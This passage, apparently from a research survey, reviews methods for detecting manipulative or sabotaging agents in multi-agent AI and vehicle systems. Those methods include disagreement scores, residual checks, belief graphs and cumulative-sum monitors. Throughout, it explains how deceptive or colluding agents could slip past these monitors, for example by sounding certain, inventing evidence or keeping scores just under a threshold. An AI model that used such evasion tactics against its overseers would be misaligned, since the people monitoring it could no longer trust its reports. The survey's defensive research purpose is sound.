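On every benchmark, a trained group with a saboteur showed less uncertainty than an untrained honest group. A threshold set before training would therefore miss most attacks afterwards. After training, average uncertainty is still about twice as high with a saboteur as without one, so an operator could lower the threshold. But the gap is small (0.05–0.07), and the paper doesn't report how much individual debates' scores vary around these averages.

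This kind of training may make manipulation harder to detect, though *The Value of Variance* doesn't test this. It seems plausible because the training rewards agents for suppressing what the detector measures. Some of the fall in uncertainty must come from better answers, which is harmless. But agents can also lower uncertainty by giving up a justified objection, and the first three terms of the reward favor that just as much. An operator who wants to use disagreement to detect manipulation should probably not also train agents to reduce it.

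### What the disagreement is about

A vote of four to one looks the same whether the dissenter has found a missing page of the log or has simply misread one. Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, tried to recover this difference from the agents' written reasoning. Five copies of one model, each with a different role such as "devil's advocate" or "systematic verifier", answered 2,750 questions without seeing one another's answers. Whenever they disagreed, the same model read all five explanations and scored the disagreement on these points:

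- how far the two sides cited the same evidence
- how much new information the minority brought
- how sound the minority's argument was
- how certain the majority sounded
- how complex the reasoning was
- whether the two sides parted ways early, midway or only at the conclusion.

A logistic regression estimated the probability that the majority was right from a weighted sum of these scores and the vote share. Its average AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.802, compared with 0.770 for counting votes. The best alternative, at 0.791, was a single call to a model that read all five answers and then gave its own answer and confidence.

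The gain in AUROC over that alternative is small and uneven. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the regression (0.766) did worse than counting votes (0.796). When the group was most divided, the single reader did slightly better on average (0.736 against 0.711). However, the regression's probabilities were closer to the actual share of correct answers, differing from it by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 for the single reader. The regression also did equally well on a benchmark it hadn't seen in training, so the pattern isn't specific to one kind of question.

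Jiang also tried groups that mixed two models. These groups disagreed less often, but their vote counts predicted errors better, with the AUROC on TruthfulQA rising from 0.798 to 0.881. This fits the warning by Yang and colleagues about agreement between agents that share a model.

For the warehouse group, reading the arguments could help an honest dissenter, since a missing page of the log would count as new information from the minority. But E can also invent a page, and a careful lie may score well with a model that rates how sound an argument looks. In Jiang's ablation on one benchmark, the most useful feature apart from vote share was how certain the majority sounded, and any participant can choose to sound certain. Jiang tested the method on honest agents, so its value against a liar is unknown. The method also has little information to use when the vote is unanimous. Its AUROC for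 unanimous answers on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, was 0.59.

### How discussion produces false consensus

Unanimous votes are more than a minor problem because groups also become unanimous when they are wrong. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how agreement develops among honest agents. Seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of code were correct, first voting independently and then debating for three rounds. After one round, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous.

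Persuasion explained very little of the rise in unanimity during debate. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them anything from their peers, unanimity rose 79.6% as much as in the full debate. It rose 91.5% as much when the judges saw their peers' verdicts without the reasoning. When they saw random verdicts with stock justifications, it rose 69% as much, and 89.5% of the changed verdicts followed the random majority. A manipulator might therefore not need a good argument if it can make the others believe that most of the group agrees with it.

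Timing matters for any detector because judges changed 11.8% of their verdicts between the blind vote and the first round, but only 0.7% and 0.1% in the later rounds. The flip rate in *The Value of Variance* counts only changes after the first round, so it would have missed nearly all of these, although the belief revision rate would have caught them. Dissent flagged two-thirds of the panel's errors before the debate and almost none afterwards. The unanimity figures come from the 291 pieces of code for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. Contested cases dropped out more often, so Shu's sample contains too many easy ones. Unanimity jumped similarly, from 55.4% to 95.3%, in a panel without the judge that caused most of the unreadable verdicts.

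Honest agents also persuade one another to abandon correct answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model debated whether given answers were correct. When they disagreed at the start, the copy that was right gave in to wrong arguments in 35–40% of cases. An operator watching these votes would see a lone participant abandon its position under pressure from two others, as in a successful attack.

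Groups can also lose the evidence that would show their consensus to be wrong. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split ethical dilemmas and news stories into short facts and gave each agent some of them, together with an initial opinion. They then checked which facts still appeared in the agents' contributions after three rounds. Opinions converged, while 22–72% of the facts most important to the question disappeared from the group's output. Models lose some facts whenever they rewrite their own text, but they lost much more in discussion. When groups of GPT-4.1 agents debated news stories, the share of important facts they retained fell by 67.8 percentage points, compared with 19.2 points when each agent revised its text alone.

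Telling agents to be stubborn kept their opinions further apart but preserved few additional facts. High disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee that the group still has the evidence it needs to settle the question.

Wan and colleagues then added one malicious agent, which received an invented claim about the news story and an opinion opposed to that of the others. The claim appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs. When it came up early in the discussion, the group later removed it in only 12.6% of cases. GPT-4.1 recognised every one of these claims as false when it could read the complete article, so the honest agents together had enough information to refute them. The groups retained only 19.3% of the important facts. The paper compares this with 46.5% without the malicious agent, but that number matches its result for ethical dilemmas, while its result for news stories is 32.2%.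 The malicious agent's effect on the facts was therefore probably smaller than the paper suggests.

A skilled persuader can lead a group further into error. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) placed one adversarial agent in debates to make coherent, confident but misleading arguments. Accuracy fell by 10–40%, and consensus on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds didn't reliably help. Retrieving documents to support an argument could strengthen the attack, because even poor documents made flawed arguments look more credible. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models resist persuasion better than other models but become much more persuasive when they share their reasoning.

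However, honest agents don't always give in. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *MADBench* (2026), three of five agents colluded on a wrong answer, but only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched. The final answer still went from right to wrong in 28.3% of the tasks that the group solved without an attack. The results may differ from Wan and colleagues' partly because the agents in *MADBench* worked on the same task and could often solve it themselves, whereas Wan and colleagues divided the evidence among the agents.

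If both honest agents keep disagreeing with the three colluders, six of the ten pairs remain in conflict, which a detector can measure. But this disagreement would not show which agents are colluding, and an operator who distrusts the minority would accuse the two honest agents.

The simplest precaution is to record each participant's answer before it sees anyone else's. In Shu's panel, disagreement among these initial answers predicted errors. The majority was right in 65.3% of the cases decided by four votes to three and in 85.5% of the others. For the warehouse group, a blind vote would record that four of the five agents first said "north", even if E later persuaded them to change their answers. The operator could then ask what new evidence changed their minds.

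When entries in a shared memory contradict each other, most designs choose one and show the agents only that entry. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, instead gave the agents a ranked list of the conflicting entries. Attacks succeeded on 7 of 122 poisoned items, down from 22, and the answers became much more accurate at the same cost. Once the agents could see the conflicts, adding a trust check on new entries made their answers less accurate.

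## Contradictions between a contribution and the shared state

A *residual* can sometimes show which participant is wrong, while a vote count can show only that the group is divided. The operator uses the rest of the shared state to predict what participant i should report. The residual is the distance between the actual report xᵢ and the prediction x̂ᵢ, written rᵢ = d(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ). The detector flags participant i when rᵢ exceeds a threshold.

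Suppose A counted 100 crates in the north warehouse at noon and C counted 100 at six, but E reports that a truck took 40 of them south at four. A's and C's counts imply that no crates left, so E's residual is 40. But combined with E's report, A's count implies that C should have found 60, and C's count implies that A should have found 140. All three participants have a residual of 40, so the operator learns that somebody is wrong but not who. Now suppose B also counted 100 at three and D counted 100 at five. Removing E's report resolves the contradiction, but removing any one of the counts does not. The operator therefore needs more overlap between reports to identify who is wrong than to detect that somebody is.

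### Cars that pool their sensor data

Researchers have developed this idea furthest for vehicles, whose views of the same street overlap. Each car scans its surroundings with lasers, uses a neural network to turn the scan into a *feature map* (a grid of numbers) and sends the map to nearby cars. A receiving car combines the maps and draws boxes around the objects it finds. *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) protects a receiving car, called the *ego* car, against a partner that adds a small, optimised distortion to its feature map so that the ego car misses or misplaces objects. The *MADE* detector computes two consistency scores for each partner.

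For the first score, the *match loss*, the ego car detects objects from its own map alone and then again after fusing in one partner's map. An algorithm pairs the boxes from the two results so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Each pair adds

max(p − p′, 0) + φ(1 − IoU),

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the object's class before and after fusion, IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and φ is a weight, set to 1. Suppose the ego car alone gives another vehicle a probability of 0.9. If fusion with E's map lowers this to 0.3 and shifts the box so that the IoU is 0.8, the pair adds 0.8. If an honest partner's map raises the probability to 0.95 with an IoU of 0.9, the pair adds only 0.1.

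The match loss averages over the objects that the ego car had already detected, so an object that appears only after fusion adds little or nothing to it. This avoids penalising an honest partner that reveals a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, but an invented cyclist would also add little or nothing. The attack in the experiments targeted only objects that the ego car would otherwise have detected.

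For the second score, the *collaborative reconstruction loss*, the detector subtracts the ego car's own feature map from the fused one and passes the difference to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Zhao and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on differences produced by honest partners, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests tampering.

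Neither score needs examples of attacks. The detector compares each score with a stock of honest cases and computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of honest cases that score at least as high) / (1 + number of honest cases).

With 2,800 honest cases, of which 27 score at least as high as the partner under inspection, p is 28/2,801, or about 0.01.

Using two tests makes the detector more likely to flag an honest partner. If each had a false-alarm rate of 5% and they were independent, an honest partner would fail at least one 9.75% of the time. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* corrects for this. With m tests and a tolerated error rate α, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives them the limits α/m, 2α/m and so on up to α. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and counts that test and all those with smaller p-values as failed. When the tests are independent,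 this keeps the expected share of false alarms among failed tests at or below α. With two tests and α = 5%, the detector flags a partner if one p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05.

MADE corrects for running two tests on each partner, but not for testing several partners. Even with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% per partner, a car with three honest partners would flag at least one of them in about 14% of frames if the errors were independent.

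### What MADE caught and whom it rejected

In simulated traffic with four cars, one of them malicious, Zhao and colleagues measured these detection and false-alarm rates:

| Strength of the distortion | Match loss alone | Reconstruction loss alone | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66.7% / 15.0% | 25.5% / 2.5% | 59.3% / 7.6% |
| 0.1 | 96.3% / 13.8% | 73.3% / 1.8% | 95.8% / 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 96.5% / 12.4% | 82.5% / 1.5% | 94.7% / 5.5% |

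Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. Combining the tests roughly halved the match loss's false alarms and lost only a few detections, except against the weakest attack. The false-alarm rate still exceeded the intended 5% in every row, probably because the honest cases used for calibration came from scenes with two or three cars, while the test scenes had four. Calibration reliably limits false alarms to the intended rate only if the honest cases resemble the cases being tested.

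A second dataset, recorded on real roads, has one car and one roadside unit. Zhao and colleagues report average precision, a standard object-detection score from 0 to 100. Under attack, the defended car scored 59.15, only 0.28 points below its score with a perfect defender. But a perfect defender here discards the car's only partner, the roadside unit, and so would a detector that always raised an alarm.

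When there was no attack, the car scored 64.97 with the roadside unit's help and would have scored 59.43 without it. Switching on MADE lowered the score with the unit's help to 60.58. The detector therefore removed about four-fifths of the benefit of cooperation, which suggests that it often rejected a benign partner. The reconstruction loss seems to be responsible, since the score was 64.87 when MADE used only the match loss.

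In simulated traffic, Zhao and colleagues also tested attacks by two or all three of the ego car's partners, which either acted independently or optimised their distortions together. The table shows average precision, and its first row uses the middle attack strength.

| Malicious partners (of three) | No defence | MADE | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36.36 | 58.49 | 59.76 |
| Two, independent | 21.55 | 55.98 | 57.40 |
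| Two, colluding | 20.20 | 53.79 | 57.40 |
| Three, independent | 15.76 | 48.51 | 49.56 |
| Three, colluding | 14.35 | 43.97 | 49.56 |

Colluders did more damage because they could split the distortion among themselves, which made each one's share look less harmful. MADE still kept much of its effectiveness when every partner was malicious, because it checks each partner's data against the ego car's own sensors, which the attackers don't control. A majority vote would have failed completely in that case.

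### A rule without honest examples

An operator may not have a stock of honest cases. For this situation, Zhao and colleagues tried a rule based on the *median absolute deviation* (MAD). It computes match losses between the final results of all pairs of cars and looks for outliers among those that involve the ego car. To get the MAD, one takes the median of all the losses, measures how far each loss lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. A loss L then has the score

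S = (L − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

and a score above 2 raises an alarm. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal curve.

Suppose the losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5. The median is 0.3 and the MAD is 0.1, so the largest loss scores about 8. With the mean and standard deviation instead, it would score just under 2 and go undetected, because the outlier inflates both.

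The rule performed much worse than the calibrated tests. Average precision was 45.89 with one attacker, 34.90 with two independent attackers and 23.85 with three. One probable reason is that the attack corrupts the ego car's own result, which then differs from both the honest cars' results and the attacker's. The rule can detect that something is wrong but has trouble identifying the right car, as with the three crate reports.

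### Later detectors for vehicles

*CP-Guard* (2024) applied consistency checks to a related task in which cars jointly map the street from above. It measured quality as the mean overlap between predicted and true regions. Under two of the three attacks tested, the defended system scored 39.30 and 39.34, close to the upper bound of 40.45. The system scored lower under the third attack, which optimises its distortion more finely.

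Its successor, *CP-Guard+* (2025), classified agents as malicious or benign on a dataset built for this purpose, with five attacks at four strengths. At a strength of 0.25, its accuracy exceeded 98% against three attacks that optimise the distortion over many steps, but was lower against a single-step attack and random noise. Accuracy combines missed attackers and false alarms, so it doesn't determine either rate. If a quarter of the agents were malicious, for example, 98% accuracy would be compatible with any false-alarm rate up to 2.7%. The result is good for known attacks, but it doesn't show that the detector would avoid flagging a benign car with an unusual view. MADE seems to have failed at this on real roads.

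### Behaviour that fits no known partner

A detector can also predict a participant's actions. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses such predictions to protect an agent from partners that reason more deeply than it does. The agent has a model of each type of partner it considers possible and updates the probability of each type as it watches its partner act. The models are nested: a level −1 agent models nobody, a level 0 agent models its partner as level −1, and a level 1 agent models its partner as level 0. An agent cannot model a partner at or above its own level, so it explains a higher-level partner's actions with the wrong model.

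In the first game, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The level 0 receiver knows two kinds of sender. One wants to keep as much as possible, so it starts with low offers, but rejections can make it offer more. The other offers random amounts, so rejecting its offers achieves nothing and the receiver should accept them all.

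A level 1 sender can exploit this by opening with a generous offer. A greedy sender would hardly ever make one, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then makes low offers, and the receiver accepts them. The receiver keeps believing the sender is random because a random sender is exactly as likely to produce a string of low offers as any other particular string. The sender kept 40–70% more than the receiver expected.

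The ℵ-IPOMDP (pronounced "aleph"; IPOMDP is the established name for this framework of nested models) adds two checks to the receiver:

- The first check asks whether the actions look typical of each known type. For a partner that acts independently in each round, it can compare how often each action occurs with how often it should. For other partners, it simulates many sequences, compresses each one with the file-compression program gzip, and looks at where the observed sequence's compression ratio falls among them. A long run of identical low offers compresses far better than random offers do.
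- The second check simulates the total reward the receiver should have earned from each type by this round, and tests whether the actual total lies between two percentiles of the simulated totals. It therefore adds up small shortfalls that no single round would reveal.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check in any round. When no type is left, it concludes that its models don't cover this partner, although it can't tell what the partner wants, and switches to a defensive policy. In the money game, it rejects every further offer, which hurts both sides. In zero-sum games, it plays to limit its worst-case loss.

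In simulations, the threat of this response mattered more than the response itself. The deceiver knew about the checks, so while still pretending to be random, it varied its offers and raised enough of them to stay within bounds. With one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. In a second game, a deeper player had been winning two points per round by seeing through its opponent's bluff. Once the opponent had the checks, it noticed the unusual behaviour and played safe, and both players earned zero.

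This protection also penalizes honest partners. The setting behind the 40% figure accepts only rewards between the 30th and 70th percentiles, so a truly random sender has about a 60% chance of failing in any given round, and one failure is permanent. Alon and colleagues found that strict settings made the receiver break off games with truly random senders and lose money. Some settings also cut the receiver's earnings against a deceiver by more than half, and no setting was best against every kind of sender. The reward check is two-sided, so an unexpectedly generous partner can also trigger it.

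These games had at most a few types of partner, each with exact probabilities for its actions. An operator would need equally good predictions of how an honest model behaves before using the method on language models, and nobody has shown that such predictions are possible for open-ended work.

### Claims that rest on abandoned premises

Most groups of language models share text, unlike cars, which share numbers, or games, which have payoffs, so the distance between a report and a prediction has no obvious unit. A *dependency graph* avoids this problem by recording which claims each claim rests on. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds a checker around such a graph. A language model, the interpreter, reads each message and translates it into operations such as "observe", "hypothesise", "support" or "revise". A conventional program then updates the graph and labels each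 claim active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

To check a new statement, the program starts at the statement's entry and follows the links to everything it rests on, directly or indirectly. The statement passes only if every claim along the way is active or resolved. Suppose C posts that the truck that left at four carried the shipment, and D concludes from this that the shipment is in the south. B then finds the truck's cargo list, which names other goods, so the status of C's claim changes to abandoned. If A later writes that the answer is "south", citing D, the check follows the links from A's statement to D's to C's and fails. Nobody has contradicted A or D, so a search for directly conflicting messages would miss the problem.

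The program can also follow the links backwards from a withdrawn claim to list every conclusion it affects. In 64 test scenarios with known dependencies, it found exactly the right conclusions in all 64, compared with 13 when it followed the links only one step. GPT-4o was also right in all 64 when given only the relevant chain, and in 61 when given the full record of about 51,000 tokens. The program's main advantage over a language model here is therefore that a query takes less than a microsecond and needs no model call.

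The larger experiments measured whether the graph helps models answer questions from current facts. In one benchmark, later facts replace 35–40% of the earlier entries. On questions that required combining several facts, five models scored 4–13% with ordinary retrieval and 64–74% with the graph. The gain was small in long everyday conversations. The average score rose from 0.202 to 0.249 on questions whose evidence had later changed, and it didn't improve on the others.

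How well the checker works depends on the interpreter. On one benchmark with tidy text, GPT-4o recorded 4,355 of 4,361 relevant withdrawals. But in a scripted 13-turn debugging conversation between three engineers, the most accurate interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of turns. Its accuracy was 30% on the four turns that matter most for detection, those that changed what the group knew or which claims still stood. Newer models may do better.

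He and colleagues tested the graph on revised facts, not on manipulators, and they assume that an adversary can't alter the conversation record. That assumption fails in the warehouse, because E can write to the channel like everyone else. E could post an invented observation, which would enter the graph as active, and every conclusion based on it would pass the check. E could also claim that B's cargo list is out of date. If the interpreter accepts this as a revision, B's true claim will no longer be active, and the check will flag the honest participants who relied on it.

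### Gaps between what participants believe

Two participants can also hold different beliefs without any of their statements conflicting. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, computed a "friction" signal for such cases from recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route. The two have slightly different maps, so "the old mill" may be two places on one map and one on the other. Each time the speaker mentions a landmark, the method records:

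1. which landmark the speaker means
2. which landmark the listener understands
3. which landmark the speaker thinks the listener understands
4. which landmark the listener thinks the speaker means.

If 1 differs from 2 while 3 equals 1 and 4 equals 2, both people are confident and mistaken about each other. Their conversation sounds perfectly smooth. The friction signal combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

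F = 0.15 × uncertainty + 0.20 × contradiction + 0.30 × hazard + 0.35 × belief conflict.

Uncertainty reflects how hesitantly the listener responds, and contradiction reflects open objections or repairs. Hazard estimates how far a mix-up could spread given the differences between the maps. Belief conflict comes from comparing the four entries. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights by hand and found that changing them by 20% didn't alter their main conclusions.

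On test conversations, the method recovered 45 of 69 misunderstandings (65%). Without the third and fourth entries, it recovered 26%, all through a fallback that uses the known differences between the maps. Average friction was 0.390 for misunderstood references and 0.193 for references still awaiting confirmation. These figures show that beliefs about beliefs matter, but not how a live detector would perform. GPT-5 inferred the third and fourth entries after the fact and could use later parts of the conversation, where people often discover their mistake, while an operator would have to decide before then.

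The people in these conversations were cooperating, so friction here measures misunderstanding. In another of the method's patterns, which fits manipulation better, the speaker knows that the listener has misunderstood and the listener doesn't. An honest speaker would normally correct the mistake, but E would leave it uncorrected after making its two true statements about the truck. A detector could look for this pattern followed by no correction, but nobody has tested that. The detector would also have to infer what E believes from E's own words, which E can choose in order to appear sincere.

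### Proposals for fuller records of belief

Two further designs would give an operator more to check against, but neither has been shown to catch manipulators. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents record every change of belief, along with the evidence for it, the reliability of its source and whether it may spread to other agents. A "cognitive firewall" would limit or reject a change that has weak evidence but strong psychological pressure behind it. A "belief" here is only a stored commitment that guides later actions, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether models really believe anything.

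Such a record would help with the takeover in which E persuades the others one by one. The votes show only that C, D, A and B changed their minds. The belief record would show that each change traces back to E's posts and that no new page of the log supports it. If E had honestly found a missing page, the changes would still trace back to E, but the operator could open the page to check it. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms remain a problem for the design and report no experiment that measures them.

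*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) separates evidence from interpretation. Observations go into a log that agents can extend but not change. Beliefs go into a graph that links each one to the observations or earlier beliefs that justify it. When a premise turns out to be false, the system removes the beliefs that depend on it and keeps the rest. This would stop E from erasing B's cargo list, though E might still persuade others to reinterpret it. So far He and Yu have a prototype and preliminary simulations of agents that manage cloud servers. They assume that the justification links are recorded securely, but a dishonest agent that writes its own justifications could undermine this.

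### What the contribution is compared with

Each of these checks compares a contribution with other information, so it can't be more reliable than that information. In the crate example, E's lie stood out because four honest counts contradicted it. If C and D join E and report 60 crates after the truck left, all five reports are consistent and every residual is zero. In some systems, certain false reports provably leave no residual.

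Honest participants can cause the same problem if they aren't independent. In *General Collaborative Intelligence*, a review of cooperating vehicles and robots, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give shared blind spots as one reason for agents to stop pooling data and work alone, because pooling then reinforces a common error. If only one agent lacked the blind spot, it would have the largest residual. Participants can also fake agreement. Li, Wang and colleagues describe a seller who controls several accounts that bid in the same auction, so that a real buyer mistakes their apparent enthusiasm for evidence of the item's value. A residual computed against those accounts would flag a buyer who thinks the item is worthless.

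The check is also least reliable when a participant's information is most useful. A car needs its partners to report what it can't see, but its own sensors then give it no prediction to compare with those reports. A detector must either trust the partner or treat new information as suspicious, and neither choice distinguishes honest partners from dishonest ones. Anthropic's groups faced the same difficulty when one member held the fact that should have decided the question.

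Operators can reduce the danger by comparing contributions with sources that no participant can alter, such as a car's own sensors or the original delivery log. MADE kept working against three attackers because it makes this kind of comparison. But such sources rarely cover everything the group is asked to find out.

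## Small inconsistencies added up over time

A single round often contains too little evidence to separate a lie from an honest mistake. Suppose the operator of the warehouse group scores each round by how much its messages conflict with the rest of the channel, using a disagreement rate or a residual. Honest rounds average 0.2 and rounds in which E pushes for "south" average 0.5, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. An alarm at 0.5 would flag half of E's rounds and 6.7% of the honest ones. If the operator averages the scores over four rounds, and the rounds vary independently, the standard deviation falls to 0.1. An alarm at 0.35 would then flag 93.3% of E's four-round blocks and still only 6.7% of the honest ones.

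But the operator doesn't know when E will start lying, and lying is harder to detect in a block with two honest and two dishonest rounds. A running total avoids this problem.

### The cumulative-sum rule

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, in 1954 in a paper on continuous inspection schemes. If x_t is the score of round t, the total starts at zero and follows

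S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k),

with an alarm when S_t exceeds h. The *allowance* k is the amount of inconsistency per round that the operator treats as normal. The *threshold* h is how much excess must build up before the alarm.

With k = 0.3 and h = 0.9, honest rounds that score 0.2 would each lower the total by 0.1, but it can't go below zero, so it stays there. Rounds that score 0.5 each raise the total by 0.2, so it reaches 1.0 in the fifth round and triggers the alarm. Rounds that score exactly 0.3 never trigger it, and a manipulator who knows k could aim for that score.

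The floor at zero matters as much as the addition. Without it, twenty honest rounds would bring the total to −2.0, and E could then lie for 15 rounds before the alarm instead of five. The reward check of Alon and colleagues has this weakness because it adds up a partner's small shortfalls from the start of the game, so a generous opening can offset them.

A textbook choice for k is the midpoint between the average honest score and the average manipulated one, here 0.35. The operator therefore has to guess how inconsistent manipulation will look. If E is subtler than the operator guessed and averages 0.34, a total with k = 0.35 will usually stay low.

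### Waiting longer for fewer false alarms

Random scatter will sometimes push the total over h even when the whole group is honest. A higher h makes this rarer but delays the alarm when someone does start lying. The trade-off is favourable because the delay grows roughly in proportion to h, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. With k = 0.3 and the scatter assumed above, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 560 honest rounds at h = 0.9 and one in about 52,000 at h = 1.8. The average delay rises only from about five rounds to about ten.

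Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this theory to language models. The task was to notice as early as possible when a single model starts to make things up. A classical result by Lorden gives the shortest delay that any detector can achieve, approximately

delay ≥ ln γ / D,

where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and D measures how strongly each observation after the change differs from those before it. CUSUM reaches this limit when false alarms are very rare, but only if each x_t is the logarithm of how much likelier the observation is after the change than before it. Any other score loses time, unless it is just a rescaled version of that one. An inconsistency score is at best a stand-in, since nobody knows the exact distribution of manipulated rounds.

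Itkin computed 33 features for each token, such as the model's own token probabilities, and estimated a minimum detection delay of about 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens. Real detectors were much slower. On 2,700 texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination, the fastest detector caught 24% of the hallucinations and reacted to those 11.5 tokens after they started. When every miss was counted as the longest possible delay, the detectors' average delays were 56–66 tokens.

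Adding up the evidence also helped less than improving the score for each token. A simple linear scorer that judged each token separately took 30.8 tokens. Of the 19.3 tokens saved by the fastest detector, 12.9 came from a better score for each token and 4.5 from the running total. The remaining 1.9 were within the noise. An operator with a weak inconsistency score should therefore improve it before relying on a running total. The hallucinations in Itkin's study were also honest failures, not manipulation.

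The unit of the false-alarm rate also matters. A typical text in this experiment had about 120 tokens, so if false alarms came at a steady rate of one per 100 tokens, about 70% of faultless texts would trigger at least one. Itkin notes that limiting false alarms to 1% of texts would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. Similarly, an operator who sets h using a false-alarm rate per round will accuse many honest groups if they work for hundreds of rounds. Keeping a separate total for each of five participants multiplies the false alarms by up to five.

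### Correcting too late

Delay has a further cost once the operator acts on the alarm. A companion to Itkin's paper, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), studies groups in which a verifier pushes beliefs towards the truth but reacts to what the agents believed some rounds earlier. In its simplest form, the group's error e changes by

e_(t+1) = e_t − αe_(t−δ),

where α is the strength of the correction and δ the delay in rounds.

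Suppose the warehouse group has overestimated a crate count by 100 for some time, and each round a verifier subtracts half of the error from six rounds earlier. Two corrections remove the error, but the verifier is still reacting to old overestimates, so it subtracts another 50 in each of the next five rounds and leaves the group's count 250 crates too low. The estimate settles on the true count only if α, the fraction subtracted each round, stays below a limit, which is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and about 0.24 for six.

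Debates among real models showed the same pattern. Groups estimated eight quantities with known values, using five open models in turn. With α = 0.5, the estimates overshot the truth in 96–100% of runs at a delay of six rounds and in 0–4% at a delay of one. The swings stayed bounded, although the formula predicts unlimited growth. They did not appear when the agents answered factual questions instead of estimating quantities, so a group choosing between north and south would probably avoid them.

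An operator therefore can't make up for a slow detector by correcting more strongly. The swings would probably also raise disagreement and residuals, so a running total could climb because of the correction rather than a manipulator. The model assumes that the verifier is always right and that faulty agents hold a fixed wrong belief, and it doesn't cover participants who respond to the correction.

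### Debt in a shared record

A CUSUM falls by k in every round, whether or not anyone has resolved anything. *Debt*, the running total of contradictions or unchecked claims that the shared state carries forward, should fall only when someone deals with an item. Open contradictions should count towards debt, and only new ones towards the CUSUM. If B and E disagree about one crate count and the operator instead scores the open dispute at 0.5 in every round, the CUSUM from the example raises an alarm in the fifth round, although nothing has happened since the first.

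Several recent papers call such unfinished business "debt", and two define the term precisely enough to compare. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) is about researchers whose AI systems produce claims faster than people can check them. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system that checks whether a financial agent may send a message, make a trade or change a policy.

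| | Verification debt | Coverage debt |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim, method or result | Required evidence or checks that are missing, out of date, unapproved or otherwise invalid for a proposed action |
| When it starts | When a later claim or decision uses an unchecked contribution | When the system evaluates the action and finds a requirement unmet |
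| How it clears | Someone checks the contribution, or an accountable person explicitly accepts the risk | Valid evidence or a valid check fills the gap |

An unchecked idea creates no verification debt as long as everyone treats it as provisional. If E posts "the truck carried the shipment", the debt begins only when someone uses the claim, such as when D concludes from it that the shipment is in the south. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a map that links questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, so that correcting one item sends everything that depends on it back for review. Work stops at *decision gates* until someone has settled or accepted the remaining debt. They don't quantify the debt, and their paper is a commentary without an experiment.

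Coverage debt is the set of gaps in the evidence for an action. The system recalculates it whenever an agent is about to act, so a gap doesn't grow with time and leaves no trace once filled. A gap can appear without anyone doing anything. For example, a fee quote may be fully supported in the morning but lack valid evidence in the afternoon because the record of the customer's fee tier has expired. The system would then give a general answer instead of a specific fee. If a proposed trade has a fresh price but no estimate of how much the trade would move it, the system allows only a simulated trade. Other gaps block the action completely.

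Tang and colleagues tested the design on 616 cases they wrote themselves, and a prototype gave the same verdict as the reference specification in all of them. They say this shows only that the program follows its rules.

Other uses of the term are less closely related to detection. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) treats poor design as a persistent stock that one successful transaction doesn't reduce, and lists stale memory and inconsistent state among its components. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) uses "contextual coherence debt" for a gap in communication protocols, which can't guarantee that agents interpret a long exchange the same way.

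None of these papers proposes debt as a manipulation detector. Searches found no study that tests a debt signal, learned or computed, against adversarial participants, so such a signal's detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

Many false alarms are likely, because verification debt grows with output and productive honest participants create a lot of it. Celik and Al-Hashimi give the example of OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, with results at different stages of verification, some of which OpenAI later revised or withdrew. The release left a lot of checking to do, but there was no sign of manipulation. An honest objector also adds to the debt if it is measured by counting open contradictions. If B stays silent about the cargo list, the record contains one fewer contradiction and looks more consistent.

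The way a system resolves contradictions can also favour the manipulator. If a shared memory resolves a contradiction by keeping only one entry, the number of open contradictions falls even if the remaining entry is false. Khan and colleagues explain that their trust check on new entries failed because it scored each entry on its own, when the useful information was in how the new entry compared with the existing one on the same subject. An operator should therefore record how each contradiction was resolved and on what evidence, as well as how many remain open.

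### SentinelNet and the lowest-ranked agents

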